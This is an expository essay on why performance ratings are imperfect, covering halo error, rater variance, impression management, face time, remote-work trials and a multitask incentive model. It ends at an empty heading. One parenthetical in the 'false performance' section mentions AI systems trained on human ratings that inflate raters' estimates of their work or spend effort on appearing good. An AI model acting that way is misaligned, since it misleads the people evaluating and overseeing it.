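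A sample without failures is therefore weak evidence about rare events. After four lessons without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still 53%. For larger samples of *n* lessons, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 100 lessons without a failure rule out a rate much above 3%. If schools learn about the humiliated pupil at all, it is because somebody complains, and they then know where to look.

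Even when a rater sees the failure, the average can hide it. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 have the same mean as scores of 3, 2, 3 and 2. In generalizability theory, the 1 is part of the variation between lessons, which is error if the aim is to estimate how good a teacher usually is. But if one such lesson is serious enough to act on, the school needs to record it separately from the average.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that a sample is good enough either. Hill and colleagues' raters gave matching scores for major mathematical errors 85% of the time, the highest figure for any item on their form, but only 13% of the variance in those scores came from differences between teachers. Most of the matches were probably cases where both raters recorded no error, which is easy when errors are rare.

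### Errors that all the raters share

Adding raters reduces error only where the raters are wrong in different ways. If they all like lively classrooms, and liveliness has nothing to do with how well someone teaches, they will all give higher scores to teachers with lively classrooms, and the analysis will count the difference as variance between teachers. If 0.15 of the 0.39 in the worked example came from this shared taste, the four raters' average would still have a reliability of 0.72 but would correlate with the real quality of the teaching at only 0.67. With an unlimited number of raters and lessons, the reliability would approach 1, but the correlation with real quality would never exceed 0.78.

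Raters can also share errors because they see the work in the same way. Weston and colleagues point out that a fixed camera can miss some of what students do, and that teachers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Everyone who scores the film misses the same things, and every visitor may see the changed behavior. The two managers who misranked the four engineers had the same problem, because both knew the engineers only from meetings.

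The MET project compared classroom observation scores with gains in pupils' test results. Scores from four full observations, two by each of two certified raters, correlated at only 0.14 with gains on state tests and 0.25 with gains on tests of higher-order skills. The small number of observations explains little of this weakness. If the four observations had a reliability of about 0.6, unlimited further observation would raise the correlations to only about 0.18 and 0.32. The low correlations do not prove that the raters were wrong, because tests leave out much of what schools want from teachers. But adding more raters with the same form would probably not have removed the difference between their judgement and the test results. People who know the teacher from another position, such as her pupils, might at least make different mistakes.

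## What do raters put in place of the work they did not see?

An appraisal form usually covers several aspects of the job, and raters often rate aspects they have seen little of. For example, most of the non-doctors who rated Australian doctors gave a mark for clinical ability. The oldest explanation is that raters fall back on their general impression of the person. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike called this "halo" in 1920, after studying ratings from the US Army.

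### What Thorndike measured

One of Thorndike's raters scored 137 aviation cadets on the Army's rating scale. In this man's ratings, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character, according to an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*. Thorndike also had eight judges' ratings of the same men's general ability as officers and their ability to fly. The ratings of these two abilities correlated at 0.67 on average, although flying is a specialised skill.

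Thorndike thought the correlations were too high and too similar to one another. Intelligent cadets may well make somewhat better leaders, but it is hard to see why a cadet's build should correlate with his intelligence almost as strongly as his leadership does. If raters had judged each quality separately, some pairs should have correlated strongly and others hardly at all. Thorndike concluded that raters could not separate the qualities, and that their general feeling about whether a man was good or bad influenced every mark.

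*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) distinguishes two forms of halo, following the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the weak form, the rater's general impression fills gaps or settles how to read something ambiguous. In the strong form, it changes the rater's judgement of something he had enough information to judge separately. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form, but the weak form alone can mislead a supervisor who misses most of the work.

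### True and illusory halo

Thorndike's argument depends on how high the correlations should have been, which nobody knows for most jobs. In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper divided halo into two parts. True halo is the correlation between aspects of the work itself, which exists because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. Illusory halo is correlation that the rater adds. *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) recounts Cooper's and Borman's argument that true halo is probably fairly high in job performance, because the tasks in one job have more in common than the traits in one personality. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones) likewise concludes that the aspects of job performance are positively correlated and that individual raters' halo cannot fully explain the correlation.

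Illusory halo comes partly from raters' beliefs about which traits go together. Raters use these beliefs to fill in what they didn't see or don't remember. A rater who believes that tidy people are reliable will tend to remember a tidy employee as reliable, especially once she has forgotten what he did. Tallarigo cites studies that found more of this distortion when raters knew little about the job or the ratee.

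Suppose a new manager has seen one of her engineers only in meetings, where he explains his work very well. She believes that people who explain things clearly are usually good at the rest of the job, so she gives him a 4 for everything she has not seen. The last two columns show the marks that a complete view of the work would justify for two engineers who look the same in meetings.

| Aspect of the work | What she saw | Her rating | Good at everything | Mainly a good talker |
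|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining his work | Many meetings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability of his code | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Training recruits | Nothing | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Her ratings are wrong by an average of 0.25 points for the first engineer and 1.25 for the second. The completed form is identical in both cases, and a reader couldn't tell that all four marks came from the same meetings.

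Cooper tested how far such beliefs influence ratings of work that people have just watched. He asked people how similar the categories on a rating form seemed to them. He then compared those similarities with the correlations between categories in ratings of Borman's videotapes. The two patterns correlated at 0.55, so the ratings did resemble people's beliefs. But they resembled the experts' scores for the same tapes much more closely, at 0.89. With a complete and recent view, raters mostly followed the work. (Other psychologists objected that the experts may have shared the raters' beliefs, in which case the 0.89 is partly agreement between two sets of beliefs.)

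### Why low halo does not prove accuracy

For decades psychologists treated halo as a sign of error, and preferred rating forms and training that made marks vary more from one aspect of the work to another. This is a mistake when the rater has not seen all of the work. To see why, suppose that skill at explaining and reliability of code, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, correlate at 0.5 across a large group of engineers. Their manager knows how well each engineer explains things but has to rate the reliability of their code without having seen any of it.

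Her best guess is that each engineer's code is half as far from the average as his explaining, so she rates someone two points above average at explaining as one point above average at code. These guesses rise and fall exactly with her ratings for explaining, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, the highest halo possible. She could avoid this by adding random scatter to her guesses until the correlation falls to its true value of 0.5.

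| How she rates the unseen code | Correlation with her ratings for explaining | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | None | 1.00 |
| Best guess from explaining | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Best guess plus random scatter | 0.50, the true value | 1.50 |

The rater with the most halo makes the smallest errors, half the size of those made by the rater whose halo is exactly right. Her best guess is still a poor substitute for reading the code, since it removes only a quarter of the error she would make by rating everyone average. It also works only if she estimates the correlation correctly. If she believes the correlation is 1 and rates the code exactly as she rates the explaining, her average squared error goes back up to 1, the same as if she had rated everyone average.

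A number of experiments found weak positive correlations between halo and accuracy. Cooper suggested that raters' beliefs about what goes together are often correct enough to help. Murphy and Balzer's results fit this explanation, since their next-day ratings had more halo and were also more accurate. But other reviewers concluded that halo has little or no relation to accuracy.

The answer also depends on what "accuracy" means. In Tallarigo's own experiment, raters whose marks showed more halo were better at distinguishing ratees on each separate aspect but worse at putting them in the right overall order. Tallarigo also measured how far the correlations between aspects in the ratings were from the true correlations, in either direction. Raters with a larger gap judged the separate aspects less accurately, so a rater can have too little halo as well as too much.

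Researchers have measured halo in different ways. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four methods. Some researchers correlated the ratings of different aspects across many ratees, and others looked for a single factor behind those correlations. A third group measured how much one rater's marks for one ratee varied from aspect to aspect, and a fourth tested whether raters differed in their overall view of particular ratees. In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) found that such measures hardly agree with one another and are unrelated to accuracy.

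Halo error is hard to measure even when expert scores for videotapes supply the true correlations. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Kevin Murphy and Douglas Reynolds showed people sets of tapes in which the aspects of performance were either closely related or hardly related. The correlations in the ratings differed reliably only when the true correlations were extremely different, and raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. Charles Lance and two colleagues reanalysed these data in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* and argued that halo could have been present throughout, with random errors hiding some of it by lowering the observed correlations. Suppose a general impression raises a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, and each set of ratings has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is below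 the true 0.8, so the usual calculation shows negative halo even though the impression coloured the ratings. If the impression instead raises a true correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.28, which is above the true one and looks like ordinary halo. Solomonson and Lance's *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (1997) supports this reading, since it found no relation between how closely the aspects were really connected and how much the general impression coloured the ratings.

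Halo is not a stable habit that an employer could look for in particular raters, either. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo errors correlated at only about 0.2 from one set of performances to another. The errors were moderately stable only when the rater saw the same people doing the same things.

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt rejected or questioned every part of the traditional view that halo is common, is the rater's error, inflates correlations and does harm. They proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo to judge rating quality, because nobody could separate true from illusory halo in ordinary ratings. Their argument against the measures is convincing, but raters' general impressions can still do harm, as they clearly do in the case of the engineer who talks well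 and writes bad code.

### How much of a rating reflects the rater?

Another manager may have a different general impression of the engineer. Each manager will then give him consistent marks across the form, but the two sets of marks will differ. This is part of the idiosyncratic rater effect, which also includes how severely a rater marks in general.

The best-known estimates come from ratings of managers by the people around them. Mount, Judge and colleagues (1998), in *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings*, concluded that distortions in such ratings depend more on the individual rater than on the rater's level in the organisation. Hoffman and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, put the individual rater's share of the variance in the 1998 study at 72%. Whether raters in the same position also share a view is disputed.

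*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two large data sets. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The ratings were for the managers' development. The last row of the table is 100% minus the published shares, which should be roughly the effect of the rater's position.

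| Source of the differences between ratings | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% |
| The ratee's performance, general and on specific aspects | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |
| Remainder | 6% | 4% |

Later summaries mostly repeat these figures correctly, including Hoffman and colleagues, who give the average rater share as 58%. But *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) calls the 21% and 25% "ratee main effects", a term that would normally cover only a person's general level of performance. Scullen and colleagues' figures also include performance on the specific aspects, so the share for general performance alone must be smaller.

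A rater share of 62% means that 62% of the variance in marks is associated with the rater, not that the rater invented 62% of anyone's mark. In a group of equally good managers, the rater's share would be high even if every rater were careful. A high rater share does limit how well anything else can predict ratings. Foster and colleagues give the example of a hiring test that correlates at 0.20 with later ratings. The test accounts for only 4% of the variance in the ratings. But if only about 25% of that variance reflects the ratee, the test accounts for 16% of the part it could predict, since no test can predict which manager an applicant will get.

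The data from Scullen and colleagues combine ratings from bosses with ratings from everyone else. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022) analysed supervisors' ratings alone, using British samples of 392 managers in a manufacturing organisation and 342 managers in banks, shops, consultancies and other firms. About two supervisors rated each manager. They report that general performance accounted for more than 27% of the variance in ratings and rater effects for more than 49%, though the exact split depends on how much the scores are averaged. In the manufacturing sample, general performance accounted for 29% of the variance in a single supervisor's score for a single aspect, and rater effects for 70%. When scores were averaged over the supervisors and all four aspects, the split was about even.

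The aspects themselves accounted for very little of the variance, roughly 1% in the manufacturing sample and at most about 11% in the other sample, which had 24 aspects in five broader groups. Although the supervisors filled in long questionnaires, with about 16 questions on each aspect in the manufacturing sample, they mostly recorded one overall opinion of each manager. Jackson and colleagues suggest that busy supervisors may give similar marks on every question, or may need to see people on more occasions before they can tell the aspects apart. High true halo would produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that the supervisors filled in what they missed. But a firm that uses such a form to find out whether someone needs help with planning rather than teamwork is probably getting very little information.

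### Bias, or a different view of the work?

Researchers usually treat whatever is specific to one rater's scores as error. Murphy and DeShon objected in 2000 that raters may disagree because they have seen different work. Suppose one supervisor knows an employee from client meetings, where he is excellent, and gives him a 5. Another knows him from the warehouse he runs, where he is disorganised, and gives him a 2. Both are right about what they saw, but the standard analysis would count their disagreement as error.

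Jackson and colleagues cite some indirect support for this from research by Michael Burke and others on jobs in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically judge the same person at the same time in the same setting. Interrater reliability there was provisionally estimated at about 0.80, well above the usual figures for supervisors. Seeing the same work therefore seems to remove much of the disagreement, although these raters may also have had simpler things to judge. Raters who watch together can also make the same mistakes.

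Jackson and colleagues used studies of assessment centres, where job candidates complete several exercises in front of trained assessors, to estimate how much of the rater's share might reflect real differences in the work. After removing the assessors' personal tendencies, two studies had found that 34% and 38% of the variance came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. Jackson and colleagues assumed that the same fraction of the supervisors' rater variance was real. In the manufacturing sample, the reliability of the overall score was 0.50 when all rater variance counted as error. Counting 38% of the remaining 0.50 as real adds about 0.19, which raises the reliability to 0.69. In the second sample, it rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

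The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. Assessment centres choose exercises that differ from one another, but two supervisors in one department may see much the same things. Nobody recorded what each supervisor in these samples had seen. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question, in which every rater judges every ratee in several known settings, but they had no such data.

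Even if the 38% is right, it is little help to an employee with only one rater. The warehouse supervisor's 2 is accurate for the warehouse but too low for the whole job, and the employee's raise depends on which supervisor happens to fill in the form. The right remedy depends on why the two supervisors disagree. If one of them dislikes the man, averaging their marks only reduces the effect of that dislike. If they know different halves of his work, the average reflects more of the work than either of them knew, and the employer would learn still more by keeping the two marks separate.

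### How closely do supervisors agree?

The rater's share of a rating is tied to how well supervisors agree. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52, the average that Viswesvaran and colleagues found in 1996, then roughly 48% of the variance in each one's ratings is either personal to that supervisor or random. Many researchers took this as proof that about half of a performance rating is error. They also used 0.52 as the reliability of ratings when correcting other results. To estimate how well a hiring test predicts performance itself, they divide the test's correlation with ratings by the square root of that reliability. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 with a reliability of 0.52, but only 0.37 with a reliability of 0.65.

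Two recent meta-analyses both estimated interrater reliability at 0.65. Speer and colleagues included only pairs of direct supervisors. Zhou and colleagues, in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), used a much larger set of 132 samples and changed the weight given to each. The two analyses probably share some data, so their results are not fully independent.

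The change in weighting can make a large difference. Suppose one study of 10,000 people finds a correlation of 0.50, and ten studies of 100 people each find 0.70. If every person counts equally, the average is 0.52, because the large study supplies most of the people. That is reasonable if all eleven studies measured the same thing and differ only by chance. If agreement really varies between workplaces, the large study is a very precise measurement of one workplace, and it should not drown out the other ten. Meta-analysts allow for this by weighting each study by

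1 / (*v* + *t*)

where *v* is the study's own sampling variance and *t* is the variance in true agreement between studies. With *t* at 0.01, the large study counts only about a quarter more than each small one, and the average rises to 0.68. The method that Zhou and colleagues used also takes both kinds of variance into account. The 1996 average was a case where this mattered, since most of the people in its sample came from Rothstein's study.

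Rothstein's ratees were themselves supervisors, and raters agree less about managerial jobs. Zhou and colleagues found an average agreement of 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs. A 1997 meta-analysis had found a similar difference, which later researchers mostly ignored. The old figure was therefore low partly because so many of the people in it held managerial jobs. Raters probably agree less about managers partly because managers do more of their work where no supervisor can see it, though the jobs differ in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues advise against using any single average, and recommend a figure for the type of job or, better, from the organisation itself.

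Individual organisations can be far from these averages. The 0.50 that Jackson and colleagues found in their manufacturing sample was for ratings averaged over about two supervisors, so one supervisor's overall ratings would correlate with another's at only about 0.33. At the high end, where agreement is 0.68, the individual rater and random error together account for at most about a third of the variance. The 62% from Scullen and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to supervisors' ratings in general. It also came from ratings of managers, and the raters included subordinates and the managers themselves.

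Raising the reliability estimate from 0.52 to 0.65 strengthens the case that supervisors' ratings reflect more than personal opinion, but supervisors can also share errors. Two supervisors who believe that clear speakers write good code will give the same marks to code that neither has read. An employee who makes a good impression on both supervisors can raise both his ratings and their reliability.

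## How do employees shape what the rater sees, and does it work?

The engineer's manager sees little of his work, but he can partly control what she does see and how much she likes him. Psychologists use the term impression management for behaviour by which ratees try to control how raters see them. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, include authentic and unconscious behaviour as well as the deceptive kind. The two-page summary that the engineer sends in December is impression management, and without it his manager would know less about his year.

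### The main tactics

| Tactic | What the engineer might do | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Compliment his manager, agree with her, do her favours | How much she likes him |
| Self-promotion | Mention his successes and claim credit for them | What she believes about his work |
| Exemplification | Answer messages at 11 p.m. | How hard she thinks he works |
| Apologies and justifications | Explain that a supplier caused the failed migration | How much she blames him for a bad result |

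He can also steer her towards his best projects, much as the Hillsborough teachers chose which of their videos the raters would see.

Flattery gives the manager no information about the engineer's code. The other tactics change her evidence or how she interprets it, so they can make her rating more or less accurate. If the engineer spent a month preventing an outage, she will probably hear about it only from him, because there was no outage for her to notice. She can also check some of what he tells her by opening the project he is proud of. It is harder for her to check why she likes him. People also come to like colleagues who do good work, so she may not know how much of her liking comes from his work and how much from his flattery.

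### Which tactics raise ratings?

In *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) studied new pairs of supervisors and subordinates. Six weeks after each pair began working together, they measured the subordinate's impression management tactics, how much the supervisor liked the subordinate, and how similar the supervisor thought the two of them were. They collected performance ratings at six months. The tactics had a significant indirect effect on ratings: using them more was associated with greater liking and perceived similarity, which were in turn associated with higher ratings. As a hypothetical example, if a one standard deviation increase in tactics went with 0.4 standard deviations more liking, and each standard deviation of liking added 0.5 standard deviations to the rating, the indirect effect through liking would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 standard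 deviations.

The ratings came months later, so they can't have caused the earlier behaviour. But Wayne and Liden measured tactics and liking at the same time, so some employees may have been friendly because their supervisors already liked them. Employees who did well in the first six weeks may also have been better liked and rated higher for that reason alone.

A 2003 meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris, as summarised by Peck and Levashina, found that ingratiation correlated with work outcomes at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in real workplaces. Many of those outcomes combined performance ratings with interview ratings and measures of career success, so the figures are not specific to appraisal.

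Peck and Levashina's analysis covered 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015 and treated appraisals separately from job interviews. They divided the tactics into those focused on the other person, such as ingratiation and favours, and those focused on oneself, such as self-promotion and exemplification. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error.

| Tactics and ratings | Studies | People | Correlation with job performance ratings | 95% confidence interval |
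|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-focused, all ratings | 4 | 4,113 | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Self-focused, all ratings | 6 | 730 | 0.18 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
| Other-focused, rater was the target of the tactics | 3 | 388 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Self-focused, rater was the target of the tactics | 5 | 631 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

The narrow interval in the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because one study must have supplied about 3,700 of the 4,113 people. Leaving that study out hardly changes the corrected correlation but lowers the uncorrected one from 0.23 to 0.15, so the estimate of 0.28 depends heavily on the correction. Ingratiation probably goes with higher ratings, but four studies are too few to show precisely by how much.

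A correlation of 0.25 is modest. At the retailer that Cappelli and Conyon studied, it would mean that a manager who used such tactics one standard deviation more than average scored about a tenth of a point higher and was about one percentage point more likely to be promoted. This matters to a manager close to a cutoff, but it is too small to move a bad manager to a top rating.

The evidence on self-promotion is less consistent. Bolino, Klotz and Daniels (2014), in *The Impact of Impression Management Over Time*, cite the 2003 meta-analysis as part of the evidence that employees who promote themselves generally get lower ratings from their supervisors. They also cite a 1994 study that linked self-promotion to less career success and ingratiation to more. Peck and Levashina's estimate is slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps partly because the category also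 includes intimidating people and appearing helpless. Overall, there is little sign that boasting to one's own supervisor helps much, and it may do harm. Employees still seem to use self-focused tactics more than other-focused ones, though only two studies measured how often employees used other-focused tactics at work.

Self-promotion works better in job interviews, where self-focused tactics correlated with ratings at 0.24. An interviewer has little to check the candidate's claims against, while a supervisor has seen at least some of the work. Bolino and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which self-promotion had a significant effect only in shorter interviews. If the same holds for appraisals, self-promotion should work best on managers who see the least of an employee's work.

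### Does impression management wear off?

These correlations can't show that the tactics made ratings less accurate, since people who get on well with their supervisors may also do better work. Bolino and colleagues addressed this with an experiment in which 86 business students each spent two hours supervising an actor who played a new bookkeeper. The researchers controlled how well he performed. In each of five rounds, he entered transactions on a worksheet for two minutes, and the student rated his performance. With some students he used ingratiation, self-promotion, apologies or justifications throughout, and with a control group he used none.

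Ingratiation made the students like him more in every round. It also raised his performance ratings, and this effect was larger in later rounds, although the researchers had expected it to fade. Self-promotion raised both liking and performance ratings throughout. Apologies helped his performance ratings at first and then lost their effect. Justifications helped somewhat, but the effect was uneven and only marginally statistically significant.

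The actor's performance was meant to be the same with every student, so the higher ratings look like errors. The students gave these ratings with both the work and the rules for doing it correctly in front of them, which resembles the strong form of halo. Self-promotion may have succeeded here because two hours with a stranger is closer to a job interview than to a year of supervision.

Bolino and colleagues then surveyed new waiting staff at two American family restaurants, first about two weeks after they started and again eight weeks later. Apologies and justifications correlated with supervisors' performance ratings at 0.25 in the first survey and −0.10 in the second. Their correlation with how much supervisors liked the employee fell from 0.44 to zero. Ingratiation had almost no correlation with performance ratings in either survey. Only 20 employees and their supervisors completed both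 surveys, so a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6. Still, excuses plausibly become less effective with repetition. A manager may accept that a supplier caused one failed migration, but by the third she will start to suspect that the engineer is at fault.

Tactics can also fail because the rater sees through them. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking, but both effects depended partly on how transparent the attempt was. Valle, Kacmar and Andrews (2015) studied 203 employees of a state agency and their 59 managers, and found that liking was more weakly related to performance ratings when managers thought the employee's attempts at influence were insincere. Brouer, Badaway and colleagues (2015), in *Political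 Skill Dimensionality and Impression Management Choice and Effective Use*, found that positive tactics went with higher ratings when the employee appeared sincere. Managers can discount flattery they recognise, so the attempts that distort ratings most are probably ones they never notice.

It may also help to have someone other than the target of the tactics give the rating. In Peck and Levashina's analysis of interviews, the tactics correlated with ratings at 0.27 when the interviewer gave the rating and at 0.11 (not significant) when an observer did. They did not have enough studies to test this for appraisals.

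### Being seen at work

Being visible at work can affect what people think of an employee. Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010), in *How passive 'face time' affects perceptions of employees*, use the term "passive face time" for the time that others see someone at work without interacting with him. In their study of professional office workers, observers thought of people they saw during normal hours as dependable, and of people they saw early in the morning or late in the evening as committed. The research suggests that observers make these inferences without setting out to judge anyone.

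A manager who passes the engineer's desk at 8 p.m. can see that he is there, but not whether he is working. If she concludes that he is committed, she may use that impression to fill in other parts of the rating form. A colleague who leaves at five and does the same work at home gets no such benefit.

Reid (2015), in *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image*, studied a consulting firm that expected people to put work before everything else. She interviewed 115 people and had access to performance evaluations and turnover data. Some consultants lived up to the ideal, some openly fell short of it, and some only appeared to live up to it, which Reid calls "passing". According to Boston University's *How Some Men in Business Pass as Ideal Workers*, some men worked 50 or 60 hours a week while colleagues took them for fully devoted. They greatly reduced their travel by concentrating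 on local clients, and made time for their families without asking permission. Reid found that men who passed could still get good reviews, while people who openly asked for lighter schedules tended to be penalized.

Passing is misleading, but it did not necessarily make the ratings less accurate. If a man served his clients as well in 55 hours as a colleague did in 80, a firm that knew his hours might have marked him down for no good reason. By hiding them, he may have got a rating closer to what his work deserved. A woman who did equally good work but was honest about her hours got a less accurate rating.

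### Does working from home hurt ratings?

If visibility matters this much, people who work from home should do worse in appraisals. Elsbach and Cable (2012) warned of this in *Why Showing Your Face at Work Matters*. Two randomised trials at one Chinese travel company have tested the prediction, with conflicting results.

In *Does Working from Home Work?*, Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2014) took call-centre employees who had volunteered to work from home at the company then called Ctrip, and randomly assigned them to home or the office for nine months. The home workers' performance rose by 13%, mostly because they took fewer breaks and sick days, and partly because they handled more calls per minute. But they were less likely to be promoted than office workers who had performed equally well.

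The obvious explanation is that managers overlooked people they did not see. But a team leader needs to know the team, and people at home may have had fewer chances to learn how to lead one. Some may also have turned down promotions that would have brought them back to the office. The firm could still count the calls of people at home, so they were only partly out of sight, and the trial provides little evidence about jobs in which nobody can count the output.

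*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month trial with 1,612 employees of the same company, by then called Trip.com, which Liang co-founded. The hybrid group could work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third, and hybrid work had no overall effect on performance reviews or promotions, according to an Indianapolis Business Journal article on an earlier version of the paper. The British Psychological Society's *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers* adds that promotions did not differ significantly over the two years after the study.

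The difference may come from how much of the week people were away. Hybrid staff still spent three days in the office, and if a manager forms an impression as quickly as Rothstein's curve suggests, she may lose little by not seeing them on the other two. Hybrid staff also sent more messages and made more group video calls, even on office days, which gave colleagues other ways to notice them. Attitudes to home working had also changed a great deal between the trials, and the jobs were different, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. The 2024 result is good evidence that working from home two days a week need not harm appraisals, but the earlier trial is still a reason for concern about people whose managers hardly ever see them.

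Employees seem to have expected a penalty anyway. ScienceBlog reports that workers, especially women, were reluctant to volunteer for the hybrid trial, probably because they feared negative judgement. Hybrid employees worked about 80 minutes less on home days and about 30 minutes more on other working days and at weekends. Some of this looks like shifting effort to days when others could see it, but that doesn't explain the extra weekend work, and people may simply have run errands on their home days.

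### When showing the work replaces the work

The effort that goes into looking good may come out of the job. *The Illusion of Competence*, a 2024 qualitative study, uses "false performance" for behaviour that improves an employee's image at the expense of actual performance, and distinguishes it from ordinary impression management, which has no such cost. It notes that earlier research generally measured tactics without considering how well people did their jobs, so nobody could tell whether heavy users were substituting tactics for good work. (Research on AI systems trained on human ratings makes a similar distinction between deceptive inflation, or making the rater overestimate the work, and overjustification, or spending effort on showing good work at a cost to the work itself.)

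In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why an employer might cause this substitution by rewarding good performance. Standard theory implied that firms should tie pay to results, yet many paid fixed wages even where good measures of output existed. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation was that most jobs include several tasks, and rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

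A small version of the model shows how this works. Suppose an employee divides his effort between visible work, *v*, and unseen work, *u*, so that his total effort is *t* = *v* + *u*. He chooses them to maximise

*b* × *v* − ½(*t* − 1)²

Here *b* is the reward for each unit of visible effort, such as the raise that comes with a higher rating. The other term is how much he dislikes his total level of effort. It is zero when that total is 1, because he doesn't mind doing a reasonable amount of work and would be bored with less.

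If *b* is 0, he chooses a total effort of 1. He has no reason to prefer either kind of work, so he can divide his effort however the employer asks. If *b* is 0.5, a unit of unseen effort costs him as much as a unit of visible effort but earns him nothing, so he does only visible work. He adds effort until one more unit would cost him as much as it earns, which happens when *t* − 1 = 0.5, so his total effort rises to 1.5.

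An employer who cares only about total effort gains from the bonus. But suppose both kinds of work matter, each has diminishing returns, and the work is worth √*v* + √*u*. Without a bonus, the employer asks for an even split and gets 2 × √0.5, or 1.41. With the bonus, the employer gets √1.5, or 1.22. The employee works 50% harder but produces 13% less value. To bring the value back to 1.41, the bonus would have to double his total effort.

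The manager in this example would see only that visible effort had tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5. Her ratings would rise, and the bonus would look like a success in the appraisal data. This is why weak incentives can be right when much of the work is unseen, even if the measures of visible work are excellent. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests dividing jobs differently, with strong incentives for employees who do mostly measurable work and a steady wage for those who do the rest. That is difficult in the engineer's case because the person who writes the code is often the best person to teach the recruits about it.

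### Objections to the model

An employee who drops all unseen work for the smallest bonus seems unrealistic. Most engineers would feel bad about ignoring their recruits, and most nurses would not neglect a patient just because nobody was looking. The model can include such professional norms as a penalty of ½*k*(*v* − *u*)² for neglecting one kind of work for the other. The larger *k* is, the more an uneven split bothers the employee.

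| Bonus and strength of the norm | Total effort | Visible | Unseen | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, even split | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Bonus of 0.5, no norm | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Bonus of 0.5, weak norm (*k* = 0.25) | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.41 |
| Bonus of 0.5, strong norm (*k* = 1) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

If the norm is strong, the employee keeps up his unseen work and does more visible work for the bonus, so the employer gains. If the norm is weak, the work is worth no more than it was without the bonus. The argument for weak incentives depends on how much employees care about the work that nobody sees, and an employer may not know this. A bonus could also weaken the norm by leading employees to think that only visible work counts.

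The model also assumes that people do a fair amount of work without any reward. If the employee would choose a total effort of only 0.2 on a fixed wage, splitting it evenly between visible and unseen work gives a value of 0.63. With a bonus of 0.5 and no norm, his effort rises to 0.7 and the value to 0.84, so paying for visible work is better even though he neglects the unseen work.

Reputation and repeated dealings can give the employee a reason to do unseen work too. Code that he wrote carelessly may fail later, and a manager who finds out can refuse him a promotion. But the later reward or penalty has to be large if it is uncertain. If only a quarter of his unseen effort is discovered while he still works for someone who can reward it, each discovered unit must earn him at least 2 to compete with a bonus of 0.5 per unit of visible effort. Rewarding him later is easier where people stay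 for many years than where they change managers every eighteen months. His reputation also depends on who is describing him, because the recruits he neglected know about it within weeks, while his manager may take a year to find out.

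## Do ratings from several vantage points fill the gaps?

The recruits whom the engineer neglected could tell his manager if somebody asked them, and multi-source feedback, also called 360-degree feedback, is a way of asking. An employer collects ratings of one person from supervisors, peers and subordinates, sometimes from clients, and often from the person himself. Most employers use the results to help people improve, though some also use them for promotion and pay.

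The argument for collecting ratings from several groups is that each can see something the others miss. A colleague who maintains the engineer's code finds out how often it breaks. A recruit knows whether the engineer answers questions, and the sales team knows whether he fixes the faults they report. The manager sees hardly any of this. Supporters of the method expect and want the groups to disagree, because asking the extra raters would waste their time if everyone gave the same ratings.

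As with two supervisors who disagree, though, a low correlation between raters in different positions could come from bias or from different views of the work. A recruit who gives the engineer a 2 may have seen neglect that the manager missed, or he may resent a fair criticism. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, add that people in different positions deal with the ratee for different purposes, which can also affect what they notice.

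### How closely do different positions agree?

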